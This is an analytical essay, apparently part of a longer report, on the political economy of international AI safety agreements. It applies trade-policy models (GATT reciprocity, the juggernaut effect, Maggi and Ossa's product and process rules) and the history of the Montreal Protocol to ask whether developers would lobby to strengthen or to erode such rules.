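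The usual figures also overstate how much policy lowered American tariffs. In the 1940s, about two-thirds of dutiable American imports carried a fixed duty per unit. A $1 duty on a $4 item is 25 percent, but it falls to 12.5 percent if the price rises to $8. Hiscox cites a calculation by Douglas Irwin that rising import prices, rather than negotiated cuts, caused over three-quarters of the measured fall in American tariffs between 1934 and 1967.

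The United States also protected domestic producers through rules other than tariffs. In 1937 it introduced quotas on dairy products, beef, potatoes and lumber that effectively canceled the tariff cuts it had negotiated with Canada. By 1939, quantitative limits covered a quarter of dutiable imports. A government could similarly undo a promise to keep an AI safety rule, for example by keeping the testing requirement but cutting the budget of the office that reads the results.

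### How one tariff cut can lead to the next

Gilligan's theory explains why exporters lobby for a deal. It doesn't by itself explain why tariffs kept falling through several decades of negotiations. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2008), in *A simple model of the juggernaut effect of trade liberalisation*, proposed that each cut changes which companies are left to lobby over the next one:

1. Governments agree to negotiate reciprocally. Exporters can now lower foreign tariffs by persuading their own government to lower its tariffs, so they lobby against protection at home.
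2. This new pressure makes it politically worthwhile for each government to cut tariffs that it previously found worthwhile to impose.
3. The cut exposes import-competing companies to more foreign competition. Some shrink and others close. Exporters sell more abroad, and new ones enter the business.
4. When the next round of talks begins, the opponents of a cut are weaker and its supporters are stronger, so governments cut again.
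5. The process can continue until no tariffs remain.

Suppose a country has a 30 percent tariff. Exporters can win a cut to 20 percent but would lose a vote on a cut to 10. Over the next few years, some of the companies that would have blocked the deeper cut go out of business. A cut to 10 percent can then pass, even though nobody has changed their mind about tariffs.

Baldwin (2016), in *The World Trade Organization and the Future of Multilateralism*, supports the model by comparing tariffs that were subject to reciprocal cuts with tariffs that were not. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, excused developing countries from reciprocal cuts, and its members left farm tariffs out of the negotiations. Rich countries' industrial tariffs fell steadily, but farm tariffs did not, and developing countries began to cut their tariffs only in the 1980s, for reasons outside GATT. If some general trend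 had been pushing all tariffs down, farm tariffs and developing countries' tariffs should have fallen along with the rest.

The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because governments did not choose the exceptions at random. They probably left out farm tariffs because farmers were politically powerful, and that power might have preserved the tariffs under any system. Baldwin himself says economists have not tested the model statistically, because they lack good historical data on tariffs.

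GATT also protected the cuts that countries had already made. A member "bound" each agreed tariff, promising not to raise it above that level. If it did, its partners could raise their tariffs on its exports. The breach would hurt the country's own exporters, so they had a reason to press their government to keep its word. This part of the trade system matters most for durability because it gave a domestic industry a financial interest in a promise made to foreigners.

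### What changes when the deal is about safety

When Brazil cuts its tariff on an American product, the American exporter sells more of it there. If Brazil adopted the yearly audit that Illinois will require of large AI developers, an American developer would benefit only indirectly, either because the audit burdened its rivals or because it could use one set of tests where it previously needed several. A US law against bribing foreign officials put American exporters in a similar position, because under it they lost contracts that competitors could still win with bribes.

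The following figures are invented. A safety rule in its home country costs a developer 5 a year. The developer also loses 8 in profit because foreign rivals that the rule does not bind take some of its sales. If other countries adopted the same rule, the developer would save 2 because one set of tests would serve several markets.

If the developer gets the rule repealed, it saves the 5 and recovers the 8, for a gain of 13. If it gets the rule extended to its rivals, it recovers the 8 and saves 2 in testing, for a gain of 10, but goes on paying the 5. Suppose that the two campaigns cost the same and the developer can run only one. Extension is the better aim when

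(chance that extension succeeds) × 10 > (chance that repeal succeeds) × 13.

The chance of extension therefore has to be more than 1.3 times the chance of repeal. If the chance of repeal is 40 percent, the chance of extension has to be more than 52 percent. If the chance of repeal is above about 77 percent, even a guaranteed extension is not enough.

More generally, let *c* be the cost of the rule, *s* the profit on lost sales and *d* the saving in duplicate tests. Repeal is worth *c* + *s* to an exporter and extension is worth *s* + *d*, so the ratio that extension has to beat is (*c* + *s*)/(*s* + *d*). The table keeps *c* at 5 and *d* at 2 and varies only *s*.

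| Profit on sales lost to unbound rivals | Gain from repeal | Gain from extension | Ratio that extension must beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 13 | 10 | 1.30 |
| 30 | 35 | 32 | 1.09 |
| 80 | 85 | 82 | 1.04 |

Losing sales to foreign competitors, the supposed reason exporters want a common rule, never makes extension worth more than repeal, because either outcome recovers the same sales. Larger losses only bring the two gains closer in relative terms, so the choice depends on each campaign's cost and odds of success. Extension is worth more than repeal only if *d*, what the common rule saves in duplicate testing, is greater than *c*, what the home rule costs. This could happen if a dozen countries each demanded their own tests of every model.

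The strengthening argument therefore depends heavily on repeal being difficult or embarrassing. A developer that campaigns openly against a popular safety law may lose customers and employees. If each campaign in the example had a 50 percent chance of success, repeal would be worth 6.5 on average and extension 5. The developer would then choose extension if the combined expense and reputational damage of campaigning were at least 1.5 higher for repeal. But getting foreign governments to legislate may be slow and expensive, and a domestic legislature is usually easier to reach. A developer might also lobby for a milder version of the rule, which the example leaves out.

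On the same figures, the developer would probably want every country to drop the rule once an extension had succeeded. The rule would still cost it 5 and save it only 2 in tests, leaving it 3 worse off than with no rule at all. If every country then dropped the rule together, the developer would gain at least 3. In this example, the erosion argument begins to apply as soon as the exporters have got the common rule they lobbied for.

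Exporters defend tariff agreements because they lose foreign sales when those agreements collapse. They would have a similar reason to defend a safety agreement if a breach by their own country lost them access to a foreign market, and if that access were worth more to them than the savings from looser rules.

The juggernaut model also fits safety rules poorly, because it depends on each step weakening the opponents of the next. A safety rule might do this to some extent, since its fixed costs might drive some smaller developers out of the market, and a yearly audit would create a business for auditors, who would want the requirement to continue. But the remaining large developers would have to pay to comply with a second, stricter rule and would not gain from it as exporters gain from a second tariff cut.

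If only the home country has the rule, company pressure for a common rule may weaken over time instead of growing. The companies with the most reason to bind foreign rivals are those losing sales to them. The longer a common rule takes, the smaller these companies may become and the less their governments may listen to them. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, and the mostly fixed costs of the American state laws would probably keep the effect small.

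Companies in the same industry may also disagree with each other. In *The Breakdown of Industrial Opposition to Trade*, Osgood (2016) documents disagreements within industries over trade liberalization and argues that they undermine united opposition to it. Similar disagreements could stop AI developers from opposing a safety rule together, but could equally stop them from campaigning together to extend one.

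### How reciprocal trade lost its support

Baldwin points out that the juggernaut can run backward, as it did in the 1930s. When tariffs rise, exporters shrink and protected companies grow, which makes the next increase easier to pass. GATT's bindings were meant to prevent this, and they helped keep tariffs low for decades. But exporters' support for reciprocal trade has since weakened in at least two ways.

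The earlier case is the Doha Round, the talks that the World Trade Organization (GATT's successor) began in 2001. The average tariff worldwide fell from 10 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2012, but not because of the talks. Many developing countries cut their tariffs without asking for anything in return because they wanted to join international production networks, which tariffs would have hindered. Baldwin argues that this left exporters in rich countries with little reason to fight protectionists at home. This was one of several obstacles to a deal. Another was that more than 100 countries had a potential veto.

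Many developing countries had not bound these lower tariffs, so they could still raise them. Something similar could happen with AI. Europe and several American states already have similar safety laws, so exporters may see little point in funding a campaign for a treaty that would require governments to keep them.

The United States turned away from reciprocal trade more openly. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 10 to 50 percent on various imports without negotiating them. By January 2026 it had placed tariffs on nearly all its trade partners, at rates that differed by country and sometimes by product (Frieden and Lake 2026). Reciprocity had lasted more than 80 years since the 1934 Act, far longer than the unilateral cuts of 1894 and 1913, but it did not make low tariffs permanent.

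The working paper *A Theory of Trade Policy Transitions* (Bowen, Broz and Rosendorff, 2023) explains the retreat through bargaining between two parties, one representing exporters and the other representing industries that compete with imports. The party in control proposes a policy, and if the other party rejects it, the existing policy continues. When tariffs start high, the exporters' party can win agreement to reciprocal free trade by paying those who lose from it, through benefits such as unemployment insurance and retraining. It can afford this only if foreign tariffs are high enough that removing them brings exporters a large gain.

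Even after free trade is in place, the losers' party would rather have a tariff if the payments to the losers are low. If imports also grow, the exporters' party may come to agree, because a tariff would reduce what it has to pay the losers and lower the price that foreign sellers receive. Rising imports alone would not end free trade, and more generous payments might have prevented the return to tariffs. The model treats foreign policy as fixed, so it leaves out bargaining over retaliation, which GATT relied on to keep exporters in favor of free trade.

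Applied to AI, the model suggests that a reciprocal safety deal would last longer if it compensated those who lost most from it, perhaps by paying for small developers' tests. It also suggests that support from both parties would do little to protect the deal, since both parties in the model come to prefer leaving.

*Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy* (Gawande, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) models the tariff that each congressional district would want and uses trade barriers from 2002 to estimate how much weight national policy gave to each group's welfare. Exporters received as much weight as the owners of capital in all import-competing industries combined. This helps explain why American tariffs stayed low even as imports from China surged after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

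Gawande and colleagues attribute the later tariffs to the decline of American manufacturing exports, which reduced exporters' influence in Congress. Their estimates cover only the early period, when exporters were strong, so the later decline in influence is their interpretation. It fits the juggernaut model in reverse, since reciprocal rules that depend on exporters' political weight would become vulnerable when exporters shrink.

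A preliminary paper by DeRemer (2023), *Exporter Influence, Globalization Backlash, and Rules vs. Power-Based Trade Agreements*, suggests that exporters may have had too much influence in the past. In his model, governments value exporters' profits more than the public does, so they negotiate lower tariffs than the public wants. With the weights in his illustration, the two governments agree on a tariff of about 2 percent of the world price. If the public gave exporters' profits no extra weight (an assumption added here), it would prefer about 7 percent. DeRemer argues that this gap leads to a backlash.

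The two accounts are compatible, since exporters could have pushed tariffs too low while they were strong and then become too weak to defend them. But DeRemer's account gives reason not to judge a safety deal by how strongly exporters support it. He notes that economists already regard exporters' influence as potentially harmful when countries negotiate over regulations, a case Maggi and Ossa have studied. For example, exporters might like a common AI rule because it replaced several strict tests with one easy one. That rule would have strong political support, but the public might have good reason to want it changed.

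Exporters' political influence also depends on whether their government lets them export. In June 2026, a US directive cut off foreign customers from two Anthropic models, so those models had no foreign sales left to lose to rivals not bound by safety rules. If such bans became common, American developers would have less to gain from extending safety rules abroad, but just as much to gain from repealing them at home.

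## Rules on products and rules on production

If Brazil dropped a test that AI models had to pass before release there, American and Chinese developers would both benefit, because they could serve Brazilian customers more cheaply. If China stopped requiring developers in the country to guard their model weights, Chinese developers would save money and their American rivals would face cheaper competition. American and Chinese developers would therefore want the same outcome from talks about the Brazilian rule but opposite outcomes from talks about the Chinese one.

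Product rules govern what may be sold in a country, wherever it was made, while process rules govern how things are made within its borders. In *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, the economists Giovanni Maggi and Ralph Ossa (2023) modeled agreements on both kinds of rule. They concluded that when producer lobbies are strong, agreements on product rules lead to excessive deregulation, while agreements on process rules tighten regulation.

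Maggi and Ossa (2020) give the full derivation in a working paper, *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* They call it "co-lobbying" when producers in different countries press a negotiation in the same direction, and "countervailing lobbying" when those producers press it in opposite directions. Tariff talks also produce countervailing lobbying, because exporters oppose the industries that compete with imports.

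### Who pays when one country acts alone

The model has many small countries, none of which can change world prices by itself. No producer has market power. Governments have already removed their tariffs, and their rules treat domestic and foreign goods alike.

For product rules, each good comes in versions that differ only in how much harm they do. Let *e* be the harm rating of the worst version a country allows on its market, so a lower *e* is a stricter rule. A version with rating *e* costs an extra 1/*e* per unit to make, and each unit does *a* × *e* of harm in the country where people use it. Buyers can't tell the versions apart and won't pay more for a safer one, so producers sell the worst version the law allows.

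If one small country tightens its product rule, producers can still sell elsewhere at the world price, so they will keep supplying that country only if its price rises by the full cost of compliance. Local buyers pay all of that cost and producers earn what they did before, so no producer has a reason to lobby over the rule.

For process rules, let *z* be the harm rating of the worst production method that a country allows within its borders. A method with rating *z* adds 1/*z* to the cost of each unit, and each unit causes harm of *b* × *z* in the country where it is made. Buyers pay the same world price wherever a good comes from, so producers in a country that tightens its process rule can't pass on any of the extra cost, and they lobby against the rule.

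Each government maximizes

(1 + γ) × producers' profits + consumer surplus − local harm.

Consumer surplus is what buyers gain by paying less than they were willing to pay. The lobby weight, γ, is the extra weight the government gives to profits because of lobbying. At γ = 0 the government maximizes its country's welfare, and at γ = 2 it counts each dollar of profit three times.

Two more numbers describe how the market responds to prices. The demand semi-elasticity, σ, is the proportional fall in purchases per unit increase in price, and the supply semi-elasticity, ε, is the proportional rise in output for the same increase.

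Consider a government that is thinking of loosening its product rule slightly. This saves buyers 1/*e*² per unit. It also adds harm of *a* for each unit they already use, and a further *aσ*/*e* because the lower price leads them to use more. The government stops loosening when the saving equals the added harm, or 1/*e*² = *a* + *aσ*/*e*. Multiplying both sides by *e*²/*a* gives the rule that a country chooses alone:

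*e*² + σ*e* = 1/*a*, or *e* = −σ/2 + √(σ²/4 + 1/*a*).

The same reasoning for a process rule starts from a saving to producers, which the government counts 1 + γ times:

*z*² + ε*z* = (1 + γ)/*b*, or *z* = −ε/2 + √(ε²/4 + (1 + γ)/*b*).

In this model, the lobby weight appears only in the process formula, so lobbies can loosen a country's process rule but have no influence on the product rule it sets alone.

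### What an agreement changes

In an agreement, governments choose their rules together to maximize the sum of their payoffs, and can compensate one another for losses. Together they can also do what none of them could do alone, which is change the world price. Let λ measure what the governments jointly gain from a slightly higher price. The formulas become

*e*² + σ*e* = (1 + σλ)/*a* for product rules

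*z*² + ε*z* = (1 + γ − ελ)/*b* for process rules.

If all countries are identical, λ is (γ + *aσe*)/(ε + σ) in talks on product rules and (γ − *bεz*)/(ε + σ) in talks on process rules. In both numerators, γ reflects the extra value that governments place on producers' gains, and the other term reflects harm. The harm term is added for product rules because a higher price discourages people from using harmful products. It is subtracted for process rules because a higher price encourages companies to produce more by harmful methods.

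Looser product rules also increase demand and raise the world price, which benefits every producer. Looser process rules increase supply, so the price falls and producers in all the other countries lose. A positive λ therefore leads governments to loosen product rules and tighten process rules.

Maggi and Ossa give no numerical example, so the table's numbers are calculated from their formulas, with both harm parameters and both semi-elasticities set to 1. The best rule for world welfare is then 0.78, and governments would agree on the same rule if there were no lobbying. A lower number means a stricter rule.

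| Lobby weight γ | Product rule set alone | Process rule set alone | Either rule under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 1.79 | 1.50 |

The last column applies to both kinds of rule only because the example gives them equal harms and semi-elasticities. At a lobby weight of 2, an agreement loosens the product rule from 0.62 to 1.19 and tightens the process rule from 1.30 to 1.19. At lobby weights below 1, an agreement loosens both rules.

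Four propositions in the working paper state the general results:

- **Proposition 3.** An agreement loosens every product rule. This holds if countries are similar enough, if demand semi-elasticities vary little with price, or if lobbies are strong enough.
- **Proposition 4.** An agreement on product rules raises the world's welfare when lobbies are weak and lowers it when they are strong. In the example, it starts to do harm at a lobby weight of about 0.85.
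- **Proposition 5.** An agreement loosens process rules when lobbies are weak and tightens them when lobbies are strong.
- **Proposition 6.** An agreement on process rules raises welfare when lobbies are weak or strong, but may lower it in between. In the example, it does harm between weights of about 0.25 and 1.

Without lobbying, countries that act alone set rules that are too strict, so some loosening improves welfare. When a group of countries tightens its product rules, demand falls and so does the world price, so people elsewhere use more of the harmful product. Tighter process rules have a similar effect by moving production to other countries. Governments acting alone don't count this harm to foreigners.

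This also explains the harmful middle range for process rules. A little lobbying loosens a process rule that was too strict to begin with. In the example, a lobby weight of 0.39 brings the rule to exactly 0.78, so any change governments then agree on makes the world worse off.

When governments negotiate both kinds of rule together, the effects on welfare partly offset each other. With a lobby weight of 2, the product rule loosens from 0.62 to 1.00 and the process rule tightens from 1.30 to 1.00. The best level for both is now 0.62, so the product rule gets worse, the process rule improves, and welfare falls overall. The working paper shows that, under strong lobbying, such a package raises welfare if the harm from using products is small enough relative to the harm from making them. It would therefore be hard to judge a broad AI treaty by counting the rules it tightened.

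### Why producers may resist a process agreement

Each lobby in the model wants loose process rules at home and strict ones abroad. But an agreement that binds everyone equally may leave every producer worse off than no agreement. In the example with a lobby weight of 2, the agreement raises every country's compliance cost from 0.77 to 0.84 per unit. The world price rises by only half as much, so producers lose about 0.04 on each unit.

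Governments agree to stricter rules because some of the profit their producers made under loose rules came at the expense of foreign producers. Once governments count those foreign losses, the extra profit no longer justifies the harm. The agreement benefits the public and, by their own measure, governments, but producers would prefer that everyone keep the looser rule.

The economist Dani Rodrik asked Maggi and Ossa whether lobbies might block an agreement that left them worse off. They replied that a government could sign without its lobbies, and that governments and lobbies taken together are better off with the agreement. This seems less reassuring for AI, because developers get another chance to stop the deal if a legislature has to approve it.

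The result therefore only partly supports the strengthening argument, which holds that exporters themselves will campaign for common rules. The model shows how governments that care a great deal about their producers could agree on stricter process rules, but not that those producers would choose strict rules everywhere over loose rules everywhere.

### Which AI duties are product rules and which are process rules

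AI duties can be sorted into the two kinds by what a developer would have to do to escape them. Sale triggers a duty if the developer would have to stop selling in the country, and production triggers it if the developer would have to move its laboratory or data center.

| Duty | How a developer could escape it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that a model must pass before release in a country | Stop offering it there | Product rule |
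| Visible marks on content from AI services | Stop offering the service there | Product rule |
| A cap on training, or a pause in it | Train elsewhere | Process rule |
| Security for model weights, for laboratories in the country | Move the weights and the laboratory | Process rule |
| Limits on how a developer uses its own unreleased models | Use them elsewhere | Process rule |
| Security for model weights, for anyone who sells in the country | Stop selling there | Neither |

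Existing laws mix the two kinds of rule. The EU Act's requirement to evaluate a model resembles a product rule, but its cybersecurity requirement concerns how the developer protects its systems. New York's law covers development as well as deployment, so a developer with a laboratory in Manhattan couldn't escape it just by refusing local customers. Incident reporting fits neither category well, since it need not change the model or how the developer builds it.

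Under this classification, the model gives more reason to worry about an international agreement on release tests than about one on training or weight security. The most familiar AI safety proposals, such as shared evaluations before release, are rules that producers everywhere would like to loosen.

They could press for that through technical standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects that future regulation may refer to standards that developers must follow, and notes work on international standards for evaluations and risk management. Trade law adds a reason to adopt such standards. Under World Trade Organization agreements, a rule based on international standards is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade, as Maggi and Ossa explain in *The Political Economy of Deep Integration* (2021). If these agreements apply to AI models, which isn't certain, a country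 that set a tougher release test than the international one would lose that presumption.

Process rules have a different weakness, because they bind only where developers work. A country with no frontier developer can promise to limit training on its soil, but it gives up little and changes nothing by doing so. A process agreement therefore depends on the few governments that host frontier developers, and other governments have to offer something other than limits on training.

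### When a country makes sale depend on production

The last duty in the table belongs to a third kind of rule. A country can restrict the sale of goods because of how foreign producers made them, for example with child labor or high carbon emissions. Maggi and Ossa leave these rules out of their model and describe them in a footnote as a "third best" tool, less efficient than regulating production where it happens. Countries usually impose them alone, in response to governments that won't regulate their own producers.

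This third kind of rule is especially important for AI. A developer trains a model once and may sell it in dozens of countries. It can't protect the weights for European customers only, because a thief who copies the file has the whole model. If a large market makes sale depend on weight security, a developer that wants to sell there has to secure the model everywhere.

The model's account of who pays suggests how developers would respond, although nobody has worked out this case formally for AI. Suppose a domestic process rule already requires an American developer to secure its weights, while its foreign rival faces no such rule. A matching condition on sales in Europe would cost the American developer little more and would burden its rival, so the two would lobby in opposite directions. The strengthening argument depends on this situation.

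The countervailing lobbying might not last. Once the condition bound the rival too, both developers would gain from a joint repeal, like the exporter in the earlier numerical example, and would turn to co-lobbying, at least over the recurring costs. They would have less reason to seek repeal over money already spent on secure buildings and equipment, because repeal wouldn't recover it.

Some evidence suggests that companies burdened by foreign rules seek similar rules for others. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the example of privacy regulation, where companies started to lobby governments after the EU increased their burden. But its conclusion is cautious, because companies that publicly support regulation may not lobby for it, and their lobbying may not succeed.

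### How well the model fits frontier AI

Maggi and Ossa designed the model for ordinary traded goods such as cars, toys and meat, and did not test its predictions against data. Several of its assumptions describe frontier AI poorly. Some of these differences change the size of the predicted effect, and others can reverse it.

Unlike small countries, the United States, China and the EU are large enough to affect the world market for AI. A large country that loosens its product rule raises the world price a little and so helps its own producers. Lobbies therefore influence the product rules of large countries even without an agreement.

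If the earlier example has just two identical countries and a lobby weight of 2, a country acting alone sets a product rule of 0.91 instead of 0.62, and a process rule of 1.25 instead of 1.30. An agreement still moves both to 1.19, so it still raises the product rule and lowers the process rule, but by less. Maggi and Ossa prove in an online appendix that the main results can hold with large countries, though some require that the countries don't differ too much. These are results 1 to 4 in the published article and 3 to 6 in the working paper.

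The working paper also suggests informally that lobbies would have to be stronger before an agreement among large countries did harm. The two-country example doesn't support this, because the lobby weight at which a product agreement starts to lower welfare falls from about 0.85 to about 0.26. With moderate lobbying, the rules that two large countries set independently are already close to the best level, so an agreement has less to correct.

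Real countries also differ greatly in how much AI they import and export. A large country that mostly buys AI from abroad has a reason to tighten its product rule, since lower demand would reduce the price it pays. A large exporter has a reason to loosen its rule, since higher demand would raise the price it receives. An agreement between the United States and a group of importing countries could therefore have effects that an example with identical countries leaves out.

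The model assumes perfect competition, in which many producers can each sell as much as they like at the world price, so a small country's product rule costs them nothing. But frontier AI has few developers, and one that loses customers in Brazil can't replace them in Japan, because it was already willing to serve everyone there who would pay. It therefore has a reason to fight Brazil's rule even if Brazil is small. A country acting alone would then set a looser product rule than the model predicts, and an agreement would have less room to loosen it further.

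A concentrated industry may also lobby more effectively. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* argues that lobbying is a coordination problem, which a few large companies can solve more easily than many small ones. In the model, this means a higher γ, which would make an agreement on product rules more dangerous and one on process rules more useful.

Other models of competition give less reason to expect loose process rules when countries act alone. *Environmental regulation and love for variety* finds that when each company sells a distinct version of a product, opening trade can make emission standards stricter or looser, depending on how much consumers value variety. Countries acting alone may even set standards at least as strict as those they would choose together. AI models also differ from one another, so competition between countries need not loosen their process rules.

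**Domestic ownership.** In the basic model, a country's own citizens own its producers, though Maggi and Ossa relax this assumption in an extension. Foreign shareholders bear part of the cost of a process rule, so a government has less reason to protect the industry and sets a stricter rule. If foreigners own half of the industry in the example, the process rule that a country sets alone at a lobby weight of 2 is 0.82 instead of 1.30. The agreed rule is still 1.19, so the agreement now loosens the process rule instead of tightening it. This matters for AI to the extent that governments discount foreign investors' profits from their developers, which they may not do if they value a domestic AI industry for military or political reasons.

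Of the basic model's assumptions, the one that harm stays at home fits frontier AI worst, and dropping it changes the results most. An AI model trained in California and used from a third country could help an attacker damage hospitals in Brazil. When part of the harm falls abroad, a government acting alone ignores that part and sets too loose a rule. Governments then have a reason to agree on tighter rules, which they lack in the basic model.

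The following table extends the original example of many small countries, with a lobby weight of 2, by letting some of the harm fall on foreigners.

| Share of harm that falls abroad | Product rule set alone | Process rule set alone | Either rule under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| Half | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Two-thirds | 1.30 | 2.54 | 1.19 |

If two-thirds of the harm falls abroad, an agreement tightens both rules even with strong lobbying. If half falls abroad, it still loosens the product rule at this lobby weight but would tighten it at any weight below 1. The prediction that agreements loosen product rules is therefore most convincing for duties that address local harms, such as poor advice to consumers. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, which are the main concern of the frontier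 laws.

Maggi and Ossa accept that harm across borders could make a product agreement beneficial even under strong lobbying. Their more robust claim is that lobbying reduces whatever benefit the agreement would otherwise have. In every row of the table, governments without lobbies would agree on 0.78, which is much stricter than 1.19.

Producers in the model can make a different version for every country at no fixed cost. In reality, different rules can require separate engineering, tests and paperwork. Harmonized voluntary standards reduce these costs, and *No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) estimated that such standards contributed up to 13 percent of the growth in global trade. For an AI developer, training a separate model for each market would cost far more than adding a local filter to a common one.

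These costs change the purpose of an agreement. Maggi and Mrázová (2024), in *Harmonization...What Else?*, model countries that want different product rules and companies that pay a fixed cost when rules differ. In their model, countries can end up with the same rule without any agreement. This spontaneous harmonization may be inefficient, so the proper role of an agreement could be to preserve differences between countries. If countries trade similar products with one another, an agreement may have an even smaller role, and under some conditions it serves only to coordinate them on one rule.

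Maggi and Mrázová also examined the popular criticism that corporate lobbying produces harmful harmonization, and found only limited support for it. This weakens the erosion argument when a duty's main cost comes from differences between countries' rules. A developer facing six incompatible release tests might accept one strict test instead, whereas the producers in Maggi and Ossa's model always want the loosest rule. But the developer would presumably still prefer one easy test. Maggi and Ossa expect that with strong enough lobbying, an agreement would still loosen product rules on average, even if it tightened them in some countries.

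Fixed costs also tempt governments to use rules as trade barriers. The economists Robert Staiger, Gene Grossman and Phillip McCalman studied companies whose fixed costs rise as the versions of a product become more different. In their model, governments may write product rules that attract companies away from other countries. Removing such discrimination is a better use of an agreement, because it sets exporters against the domestic companies that the rule protects. If a country designed its AI tests so that only domestic developers could easily pass, foreign pressure to change them would not necessarily reduce safety.

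In Maggi and Ossa's model, only producers lobby and the public cannot organize, but actual talks on product rules have met organized public opposition. In 2015 an estimated 250,000 people protested in Berlin against proposed EU agreements with the United States and Canada. Maggi and Ossa recount that many opponents objected specifically to the provisions on regulation and investment. The agreement with the United States stalled, and the one with Canada almost failed. Even strong co-lobbying by companies can therefore fail to produce a deal. It is unclear whether AI standards would attract similar attention, since a change in the pass mark of a technical test is less visible than a new trade treaty.

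The model also leaves out enforcement by assuming that governments apply the rules they agree on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that see AI as a race weaken regulation at home and commit to little abroad. It cites the G7's Hiroshima Process, where reporting on the risks of advanced models is voluntary so that no country harms its own competitiveness.

The first half of this argument is similar to the case of countries with strong lobbies, which set loose process rules when they act alone. The second half is a problem for Maggi and Ossa's optimistic result, which requires the same governments to agree on strict process rules. They might want such rules but doubt that their rivals would obey them, especially since breaches of process rules are harder to see from abroad than breaches of product rules.

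### What the model implies about change over time

Maggi and Ossa compare a world with an agreement to a world without one. Their model is static, so technology doesn't advance, lobbies don't grow, and governments negotiate only once. Any claim that reciprocal AI rules will tighten or loosen over the years is therefore an inference from the model.

One such inference concerns what happens if AI companies gain political influence as their revenue grows. If the lobby weight rises from 0 to 4 in the original example, a small country's own product rule stays at 0.62, while the agreed product rule loosens from 0.78 to 1.50. An agreement therefore exposes the product rule to lobbying that would otherwise have no effect on it. A process rule that the country sets alone is already exposed to lobbying, and it loosens from 0.62 to 1.79. An agreement reduces that change, since the agreed rule loosens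 only from 0.78 to 1.50.

This gives some support to both arguments about durability. As the industry grew stronger, reciprocity would make product rules erode more and process rules erode less. But the agreed process rule still loosens. It would tighten over time only if the model included something more, such as a growing share of harm abroad or a public that became more worried about AI.

The inference also assumes that governments renegotiate whenever the lobby weight changes. If an agreement were hard to amend, a rule set while lobbies were weak would keep its original text as they grew stronger, but it would also be exposed to drift.

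## Ozone and bribery agreements that regulated firms helped to spread

The best evidence for the strengthening argument comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997. In both cases, the United States first regulated its own companies while their main foreign rivals faced no such rule, and American companies later supported a treaty to bind those rivals. The ozone treaty then became much stricter. The bribery treaty's text has not changed, but few members have enforced it actively, and the United States cut back its enforcement in 2025.

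### Eight years of lost sales without a campaign

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States then accounted for nearly half of world CFC use (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). American shoppers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, but European governments refused to do the same.

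Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market. The lost demand left their factories with spare capacity, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its CFC controls beyond aerosols, DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, helped to organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist. In 1983 the US government asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban. Sunstein notes that this would have burdened foreigners at little or no extra cost to Americans, yet American industry groups objected vigorously because they feared it would lead to more controls on CFCs. They apparently preferred leaving their rivals unregulated to strengthening the case for regulating CFCs. If the strengthening argument were right in its simplest form, these companies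 should have campaigned for a European ban.

### What changed in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, later called the ozone hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists found that growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they modeled. EPA officials were already talking about an immediate 85 percent cut in CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that one of the DuPont scientists and the Alliance's director thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

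In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international controls. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), the Senate testimony of the chief American negotiator, describes it as by then a coalition of about 500 producers and users. Later that month DuPont published its own statement supporting a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company argued that only joint action would work, partly because controls raised questions of fairness in trade. It also asked the EPA to seek a consensus with industry and environmental groups that could guide the treaty talks and any further American rules "consistent with international agreements".

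That last request suggests that DuPont wanted the treaty to restrain American regulators as well as European competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont preferred an international regime weakened by compromise to stricter rules at home. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted them replaced in about ten. The company's support also depended on whether American officials could ensure that the treaty gave European producers no competitive advantage.

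DuPont also had a commercial reason to support a worldwide limit on CFCs. The most common CFCs were cheap bulk chemicals with thin margins. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could compete because the substitutes were so difficult to make. But nobody would buy them while CFCs remained on sale. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, then stopped for lack of a market. A worldwide limit could create that market, and customers had little reason to fight the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

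DuPont's behavior at the signing suggests that it was less confident about substitutes than European producers thought when they suspected it of having already developed them in secret. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* quoted a DuPont spokeswoman saying that the treaty's cuts were unnecessary and that substitutes were still five to seven years away. DuPont had asked for a limit on growth, but the governments agreed to a 50 percent reduction.

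### A ban on trade with outsiders

The Protocol required industrialized countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. Developing countries could increase theirs for ten years, up to a limit, before they had to make the same reduction. A chemical company could still move its factory to a country that had not signed. DuPont itself warned about this, and the treaty addressed it with trade measures.

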